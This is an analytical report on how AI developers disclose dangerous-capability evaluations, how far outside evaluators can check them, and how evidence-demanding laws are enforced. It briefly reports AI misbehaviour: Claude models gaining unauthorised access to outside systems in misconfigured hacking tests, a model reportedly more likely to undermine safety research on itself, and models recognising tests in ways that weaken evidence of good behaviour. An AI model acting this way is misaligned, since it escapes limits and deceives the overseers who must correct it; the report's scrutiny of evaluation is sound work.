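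Sixteen of the 23 items were at least partly met by one or more companies, and eight of those were fully met, so each company could improve by copying the others. No company met the other seven even partly. None printed a sample question, fully described its elicitation or stated concretely which results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each test, but not how it would combine them.

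Anthropic did not publish the questions in one of its private tests, a set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions", so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure. The ability to plan a procedure would be much more worrying.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added other researchers' published human scores, they found that Gemini had beaten human experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the rest. The experts had taken a harder version of one of the tests, so that comparison favors the model. Even so, readers of Google's report would have learned that Gemini had improved, but not that its scores were comparable to those of experts.

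These reports are old by the industry's standards, and Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was becoming more detailed. OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra would probably rate higher on thresholds and safeguards than they would, because OpenAI explains most of its biological warning levels and adjusts for refusals.

### How a complete report can describe a poor test

STREAM grades only the reporting. Suppose a company asks its model ten questions, gets four correct answers and discloses everything on the list, including a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74%. The company would get full marks for a test that can't distinguish a weak model from a strong one. The disclosure is still useful, because readers can see how uninformative the test is.

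Laboratories sometimes leave out a test's limitations because they can't yet see them. In its o3 report, OpenAI said it used a version of a virology test in which the model picks a single answer. On that version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which designed the test, then recommended a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that one, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version may have been unable to measure further improvement. Because SecureBio's recommendation came out after the report, OpenAI could hardly have warned readers that it was departing from it.

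A company can also describe a good test outside its report. Google, for example, published the methods behind its deception tests in a separate paper. Under STREAM's rule, which so far covers only chemistry and biology, details published elsewhere would earn no credit. The rule is harsh, but it spares readers from searching several documents to find out what a score means.

### Results before and after safeguards

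*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should test every model both with and without its safeguards. Results without safeguards show what an attacker could get by evading or removing them, and results with safeguards show whether they work. OpenAI reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic reported only results without safeguards for Claude 3.5, and Google reported only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. For Llama 3.1, Meta wrote only that it had not detected meaningful help to attackers.

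Bowen and colleagues ran a small experiment that shows why one kind of test isn't enough. They had no access to models without safeguards, so they measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests an attacker might make.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
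| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if we compare only their knowledge, but GPT-4o was far more willing to help. Comparing only refusals makes o1 look as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though o1 was more knowledgeable and could have given more knowledgeable help to anyone who got past its refusals.

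Some outside testers now state which safeguards were on during their tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for the tests. Those filters are separate from the model and block users' questions, so the model itself may still have refused some questions. The report disclosed the filters' status in one sentence, which revealed nothing useful to an attacker.

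### Missing and late reports

Some companies have released models without any safety report. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no system card for xAI's Grok 3 and no safety tests in the model's announcement. DeepSeek published a 22-page technical report on its R1 model, but it contained no safety tests either.

Other reports came late. OpenAI built o3 into Deep Research, its tool for online research, before publishing a card for the model. In July 2025, Bowen and colleagues wrote that the card was still only promised, although OpenAI had published it in April. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" with a 17-page card and put off the detailed technical report until general availability. When companies release models this way, people can use a model for months before the full evidence is published.

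The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) recorded which tests eight companies mentioned for their main models late that year.

| Company and model | Biological and chemical | Cyber | AI research | Deception and scheming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Biological only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Mainly biological | Yes | Yes | Yes |
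| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes, without details | Yes, few details | No | No |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No | No | No | No |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | No | No | No | No |

A "no" means that the company mentioned no such test, though it may have run one privately. The three companies with nothing in any column are all Chinese and all release open-weight models, which they can't withdraw if evidence of danger emerges later.

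By mid-2026 the order had changed little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, and gives failing grades to Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. xAI still had published no results on AI research. Seven outside experts set the grades, using evidence up to 3 June.

The index also grades information sharing, but this grade is less relevant to capability reports than its name suggests. Companies gain marks for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so Anthropic's B+ partly reflects how it engages with the institute and its causes.

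Counting model cards is also a poor way to measure disclosure. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They found a card for 498 and safety information for 376. But the safety sections often contained only general warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", that were not based on any test. A model's popularity did not predict how well its developer had documented it.

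### Wider counts of what companies disclose

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues also looked for the basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as the prompt template and the token limit. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the settings and the developers none. The data come partly from a database that volunteers help to fill, so a setting that a company published in a long PDF may count as missing. The figures therefore probably exaggerate the problem, though a setting that volunteers can't find is also of little use to other readers.

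*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, examined reporting on social impacts such as bias, privacy and energy use. The study helps explain why companies leave things out, although these impacts aren't capabilities. It scored 186 release reports from developers and 183 later sources, most of them by outsiders, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one. Developers averaged 0.72 and outsiders 2.62.

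Part of that gap probably comes from the method, because a developer who doesn't mention bias scores 0 for it, while an outsider who doesn't study bias has no paper to score. The trend within companies is harder to explain this way. Meta scored 3 on bias for Llama 2 but 1 for Llama 4, so it evidently already knew how to report on bias. Its score for environmental costs stayed at 3, while reporting on those costs fell sharply across the industry after 2023.

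In interviews, one developer explained the lack of environmental reporting by saying that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that companies often run such evaluations only when they help sell the product, affect the business or satisfy a regulator. A third cited a lack of good tests, which explains missing privacy results better than missing energy figures, since companies used to report energy use in detail.

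*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers a wider range of subjects, from training data to economic impact. The average company score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Scores varied widely among the 13 companies, which Stanford University (2025) describes as forming three clusters at about 75, 35 and 15 points.

The fall is partly due to changes in measurement. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* explains that the 2025 edition was the first to revise the original criteria, and companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI entered for the first time. If three newcomers scored 15 each, the other ten would have averaged 47.5, still well below 58. New entrants alone therefore probably don't explain the fall, but tougher criteria might explain much of the rest. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, but the new criteria make it hard to tell how much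 less it disclosed.

Companies were most secretive about training data and computing power. Secrecy about training data makes capability scores harder to trust, because outsiders can't check whether the data included the test questions.

These studies agree, but they come from a fairly small group of researchers. Rishi Bommasani worked on both STREAM and the Transparency Index. Michael Riegler co-wrote both studies by Reuel and colleagues and led the most detailed criticism of Anthropic's 2026 card.

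### Simula's reading of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

That criticism came from a centre at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, which compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal software, and others on large computing budgets or settings that the company doesn't offer to the public. Both models were also offline when Simula published the analysis, because of the US export controls.

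Simula's most serious complaint is that Anthropic's card reports two safety declines but gives them little emphasis beneath a reassuring headline. According to Simula, UK AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its own behaviour. The model also became worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input. Simula's summary doesn't give the rates behind the sevenfold rise, and a rise from 0.1% would be much less alarming than one from 10%. Simula adds that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 show comparable declines.

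Simula also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about test material that had leaked into its training data, though Simula judged that Anthropic still disclosed more about such leaks than OpenAI or Google did. The company also added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. An outsider who tested the public model could therefore record a low score and mistake it for the model's limit.

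### Why companies withhold details

Some details are dangerous to publish. A sample question about modifying a virus or a description of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest blacking out the name of the pathogen and the key steps, as OpenAI did with sample questions in 2024. Safety concerns don't explain why a company leaves out its margins of error or the number of times it ran a test.

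Companies also have good reason to keep most test questions out of later models' training data, but printing one of Anthropic's 33 bioweapons questions would have exposed only 3% of the test.

Protecting trade secrets is a plausible reason for a company to be vague about its elicitation methods, because a rival could copy its prompts and tools, and outsiders can't easily judge how valuable those are. Reporting token limits and the number of attempts would reveal much less, and these details often affect the score more.

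Cost is an obstacle to human baselines. In one of STREAM's invented examples, 15 experts earn $200 an hour for up to eight hours, for a total of up to $24,000 before bonuses. A small developer might struggle to pay that for every test, but a leading company could easily afford it. Most other items take only a few sentences to report if the company has already done the work.

None of these reasons explains why Google left out expert scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other researchers had already published the scores, and OpenAI and Anthropic included those for the virology test in their reports. Google may not have thought to include them, but leaving them out meant it didn't have to report that its model had beaten experts on half of the tests.

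Customers seem to influence disclosure too. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies selling mainly to other businesses scored about five times as high as the rest on disclosing how they built their models. Business customers may ask harder questions than the public does, though four companies are too few to be sure.

McCaslin and colleagues propose that companies give details that really are sensitive to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then adds a statement to the public report. This is a sensible compromise for jailbreaks and prompts, but readers have to trust that body instead of seeing the evidence. The body needs enough time, and Apollo had only three days with Astra. It must also be free to criticise, which is doubtful for an American institute that officials have told to stop publishing assessments.

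Staff from METR and SecureBio, which both check models for a living, helped write the standard, so their organisations could gain work or influence from this proposal. It may still be a good idea, but their involvement is a reason to look closely at what the checker promises. Readers would learn very little from a statement that the checker had received the company's elicitation methods. It would be much more useful for the checker to state that it had tried to raise the score itself, how long it spent and whether it succeeded.

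## How far outside evaluators can check laboratories' claims

To test a company's claims rather than just check its paperwork, an outside evaluator needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, enough time, the company's unpublished data, freedom to publish, and funding from someone other than the company. Most evaluators have much less. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use.

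### What fails without access, time or data

An evaluator who can't switch off a model's safeguards may measure refusals instead of ability, as Vals AI did with Fable 5. But a model without safeguards can do damage in a badly built test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Companies therefore have good reason to inspect an evaluator's set-up before handing over a model without safeguards.

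Too little time tends to lower scores and keeps evaluators from following up odd results. Apollo had three days with Astra, while METR spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026. Even 11 weeks is short for the amount of material. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Six people each reading one flagged transcript a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost 13 years. Anthropic had Claude read them instead. An outside evaluator would probably also need an AI model to do the reading, and might have to use the company's own.

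Evaluators who read a random sample of transcripts can easily miss rare incidents. Anthropic's original search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. If each was in a single transcript, an evaluator who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them.

An evaluator without access to a company's unpublished data can check the company's reasoning but not whether its evidence is complete. Anthropic's original search missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Its staff noticed the missing transcripts in August because they had to gather data to share with METR.

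### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The argument combines eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that the company would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

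In October, METR published a review of this argument by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

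METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not much of its argument. The difference matters because limited capability stops being reassuring once a stronger model arrives, while a good safeguard might still work. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so anyone who read only that report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

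Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after hearing from the company and kept all their conclusions. This is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism, although a review that agrees with the main conclusion is easier to allow than one that rejects it.

METR had been harsher in the spring, when its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the claim of a very low risk from AI that automates research. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report as the update anticipated. It had also published two versions of its March review of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Readers can therefore see how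 METR's opinion changed after it dealt with the company.

METR had its deepest access for two documents it published on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI was speeding up the company's own research.

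| METR review, 2026 | What METR could see | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| March, sabotage risk | Unredacted report | Models that recognise tests may weaken the evidence that they behave well |
| May, automated research | Report and further unpublished material | The report does not adequately support its conclusion |
| October, misalignment | Internal report only | Risk probably low, but the evidence is far from adequate |
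| November, automated research | Private report, internal data and staff interviews | Risk low, but the warning threshold may have been crossed |

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Readers can't check that estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it relied heavily on its researchers' judgment. METR saw far more in November than it had for its October review, which it published in full, but the public got less of the evidence.

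Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said Anthropic made them because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a real safety argument, but both reasons favour hiding the same details, so outsiders can't tell which one decided any particular redaction. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

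### The British test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

UK AISI checks some claims by running the models itself. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over a simulated company network without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute had hardened the network and not deliberately planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

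Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. A setup error gave the models more starting access than the institute intended, so their success doesn't show that they could have gained that access themselves. The network also had no active defenders, who might have noticed and stopped the intrusion. And the institute switched off the models' safeguards, as it had for the American models in the joint Kimi K3 test.

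The setup error weakens the result but doesn't invalidate it. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the error can't explain why only the newer models succeeded. The phrase "every completed run" could also mislead, depending on which runs it excludes. Leaving out runs that crashed for technical reasons does no harm, but leaving out runs in which a model got stuck would make the record look better than it was.

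OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for cyber risk, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its rating of the newer one in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. UK AISI says its own results support the rating, so it was confirming a risk that OpenAI had admitted. That is much easier than confirming a company's reassurance. When METR checked a reassurance from Anthropic, it had to consider whether Anthropic had overlooked something.

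The results also show how quickly reassurances based on limited capability can become outdated. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat even the institute's small, weakly defended test network. Eight months later, two models were reliably beating the institute's hardest network.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI needed no special access for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

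The models did better on some tasks than others. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor did. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. This is a risk when a language model marks another model's answers, because a judge with the same preference could have missed much of what Epoch's staff disliked.

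Epoch wrote the tasks, set the standard and did the marking, so its 17-point gap applies to Epoch's kind of work. A law firm or a hospital might rank the two models in the opposite order. But the test gives reason to doubt any claim that two models are equally useful because their index scores match. Epoch didn't need a company's permission to run the test, so no company could stop it from publishing the result. However, Epoch couldn't have used an outside test like this to check Anthropic's monitoring or its internal use of AI.

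### Who pays, who chooses and who can veto

An evaluator that depends on fees from the companies it assesses has a reason to be lenient. UK AISI, METR and Epoch don't depend on such fees, but METR uses free tokens from the companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to Scripps News. A company could punish a harsh review by withdrawing those tokens.

Epoch has had a more serious conflict of interest. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch introduced in November 2024. Their contract kept Epoch from disclosing the funding until around the announcement of OpenAI's o3 model that December, when OpenAI advertised a record score of about 25%. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know who was paying. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set, under a verbal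 agreement not to train on them.

OpenAI paid for Epoch's benchmark, saw most of the answers and then advertised its model's score. Outsiders had to trust that the company had kept an unwritten agreement with Epoch. Epoch acknowledged in January 2025 that it should have been more open. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. The released version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but the model, the test set and the computing budget had all changed, so the drop from the advertised score proves little about cheating.

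Companies can also influence an assessment by choosing the reviewer. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers and had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

Suppose a company's safety claim is as likely to be sound as not. A competent reviewer would endorse a sound claim 90% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time. If the reviewer will publish whatever the verdict, an endorsement raises the chance that the claim is sound from 50% to 75%:

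0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75

Now suppose the company hires three such reviewers, who judge independently, and can suppress any critical review. An unsound claim gets at least one endorsement about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), and a sound claim almost always gets one. A reader who learns only that a reviewer endorsed the claim should now put the chance that it is sound at about 60%. The company's power to suppress reviews has removed most of the value of the reviewers' work, even though they are as honest and skilled as before.

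Anthropic loosened its terms in October 2026, when it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the access that its own risk teams have. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted content. The company is also developing two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier would have less access but similar publication rights, while those in the bottom tier would do narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

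SecureBio started in the bottom tier, with a review of the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August report. Reuters writes that Anthropic would consider giving it more access and better publication rights afterwards. SecureBio may write exactly what it thinks, but it writes knowing that Anthropic will decide whether it gets that access and those rights.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that even the top tier is enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thinks a team that size would spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. His firm sells security services and may gain from demand for larger audits, but the 9.2 million flagged transcripts support his point.

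More access seems to help. In a progress report to its donors, METR (2026) wrote that its access in a pilot study of four companies let it set a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. The study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated in it that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the conclusions. METR had an obvious reason to tell donors that the project had gone well, but the statement on redactions would be risky if any of the four companies could contradict it.

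Companies also have a security reason to limit access. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models in March and had probed its systems in May, trying to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. The May attempt failed, and METR believes that no sensitive information was taken in either incident. Still, each evaluator that holds a laboratory's secrets is another target for theft. Letting evaluators work on the company's own machines reduces this risk but makes it easier for the company to watch what they do.

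### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An evaluator also depends on a company's employees who can tell it where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

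The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

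Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can share information with an evaluator for good reasons and still break a rule, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. To judge, outsiders would need to see the messages, the policy and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches. Whatever the company's motive, other employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell METR. A few days after the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff in private.

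Around the same time, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he wrote that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". He was mainly concerned about their culture rather than any particular rule. His criticism deserves more weight than most because he knew how OpenAI wrote its system cards better than almost anyone outside the company could. However, a complaint about culture is hard for an evaluator to test.

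### Audit cards, assurance levels and a clearinghouse

Staufer and colleagues propose the remedy that takes the least effort, an audit card, which can be a section of an existing report. It describes who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It should also justify their choices and state the assumptions and limitations. Of the 20 reports they scored, only 12 stated any assumptions and only three described the evaluators' background. The outside evaluators did no better than the companies at disclosing conflicts of interest. All seven reports from METR, Apollo and UK AISI scored zero for disclosing how the evaluators were chosen and paid, while three company reports got partial credit.

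An audit card would have immediately revealed OpenAI's role in FrontierMath, if the contract had allowed Epoch to fill it in. But audit cards, like STREAM, grade only the reporting, so an evaluation with no independent review can still get full marks on that item if its report discloses and justifies the lack of review.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much confidence their audits deserve, and define four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. Audits at AAL-1, which they consider the best of current practice, rely heavily on what the company provides and mainly cover particular systems. At AAL-2, auditors see more unpublished information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. METR's October review would rank near the bottom of this scale, and its November work looks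 closer to AAL-2.

The levels would stop a company from presenting a light review as a thorough one, but Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. For now, even good auditors have to assume that the company isn't deceiving them in some important way. Customers might also read "AAL-2" as a safety grade, but it describes only the depth of the audit, and a dangerous model could be audited very thoroughly. The paper's co-authors included staff of METR, Apollo and Epoch, which could all gain work from more auditing. Co-authors Anka Reuel and Stephen Casper also worked on the audit cards, so the two proposals aren't fully independent.

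The assurance levels leave open who hires the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Those companies could no longer shop for a friendly auditor, and auditors would have less reason to please them in the hope of being rehired.

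The fees are a weak point because a company that expects a bad audit can choose not to opt in. Political control is another. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so it wants private auditors to do the testing, but the government would still oversee the body that accredits and assigns them. An administration that can tell CAISI to stop publishing could also pressure a clearinghouse. Assigning auditors neutrally may also mean less expertise, since few organisations can assess a leading laboratory and the next one on the list may not be among them.

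Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that outside verification is valuable but that talk of "auditing" is premature, an objection that applies to any scheme of accredited audits. Accountants can check a balance sheet because they have agreed rules for what it should contain. Companies rarely make structured claims about losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk, so an auditor would often have to give an opinion on another opinion. Cotra wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can work out what the standards should be.

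Brundage and colleagues reply, in effect, that publication can't be enough, because some evidence is legitimately secret and takes an expert to interpret. Anthropic's November redactions support both positions. The redacted details might have helped other developers work faster, but without them nobody outside could check whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly. A second evaluator with the same access could have checked METR's interpretation without publishing more of Anthropic's secrets, but Anthropic would have had to grant that access.

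## Whether rules that demand evidence can be enforced

Outside evaluators usually depend on a company's permission because few laws require developers to give them access. But the EU, California and New York now have laws that make the largest developers publish or hand over evidence about the risks of their models. American intelligence agencies have also had written standards for their own analysis since 2007. These rules will improve capability reports only if someone can enforce them.

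### Five steps of enforcement

Enforcing a speed limit requires five conditions. The law must set the limit, courts must accept radar readings as evidence, police must be allowed to measure speeds from the roadside, they must do so often enough to catch some speeders, and those speeders must pay a fine. If any condition fails, drivers can ignore the limit.

A rule that demands evidence about AI has to define the claim, settle what counts as evidence, give someone access to check it, and provide a way to detect breaches and penalize them. Lawmakers often write the first step and assume the others. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, which lists obligations that form a sequence but leaves their prerequisites unstated.

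| Rule | Claim | Evidence | Who can check | How breaches come to light | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 203 (US intelligence) | Analysts' judgments are sound and independent | Sources, reasoning, stated uncertainty | Reviewers inside the agencies | Internal reviews and complaints | None specified |
| EU AI Act | The developer assesses and reduces serious risks | Tests and a report to the European Commission | The Commission, which can demand the model | Company reports, requests for documents, tests | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
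| California's SB 53 | The company follows its own safety plan | Mostly whatever the plan specifies | The attorney general, by investigating | Incident reports, whistleblowers, outsiders | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | A new state office and the attorney general | The same, plus reports from the public | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
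| White House accord | The company's controls work | An audit | An auditor the company hires | The auditor's reports to the board | None |

### Directive 203

The current version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 dates from January 2015, with technical amendments from December 2022. It requires analysis to be objective, timely, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources. Analysts must also describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones. They must express probability in terms with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for a 55–80% chance and "very unlikely" for 5–20%.

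Outsiders can check a published report against some of these standards, but analysts have ways around them. The word "could" is not on the probability scale, so the agencies can write that AI could help design weapons without committing to a probability. The duty to explain changes also works poorly for omissions. When the agencies dropped election interference from the 2026 threat assessment, reviewers had no new judgment to compare with the old one.

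Reviewers inside the agencies check finished reports, and an ombudsman hears analysts' complaints. In January 2021 the ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he had found politicization in work on election interference, partly because analysts covering Russia and those covering China had used different standards. The directive sets no penalty for such a breach.

The people who could penalize violations of the directive include the superiors whose pressure it is meant to resist. In spring 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint estimates, judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang Tren de Aragua, contradicting a claim President Trump had used to justify deportations. An aide to Tulsi Gabbard had asked for a rewrite so that critics couldn't use the text against her or the president. In May she dismissed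 the council's acting chair and his deputy, which her office presented as part of a campaign against politicization. Whatever her reasons, analysts saw colleagues lose their posts soon after an unwelcome finding.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since 2 August 2025. Their developers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has systemic risk.

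In 2025, independent experts drew up a Code of Practice for the European Commission that sets out detailed steps for meeting these duties under the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it send the Commission a report on each model with systemic risk. They agree to minimise the risk of under-elicitation, where tests fail to bring out a model's full capabilities. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

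The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through appointed experts, order changes, and take a model off the European market. It can also fine a company for refusing access or supplying misleading information. The EU's rule is the strongest of the five on paper because no other rule in the table gives an outsider the right to examine a model.

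Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply with the EU AI Act. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but it did not propose changing the timetable for these model duties. By early December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, and it appears to have fined nobody under them.

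### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law of its kind. Its main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also follow the framework, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why and keep the full version for five years.

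Under SB 53, California's AI safety law, a company writes the safety plan that the state holds it to. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the duty as little more than having to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A company can lower its legal risk by writing a vaguer plan, and SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit that might expose the vagueness. The law bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a mistaken statement is lawful if the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

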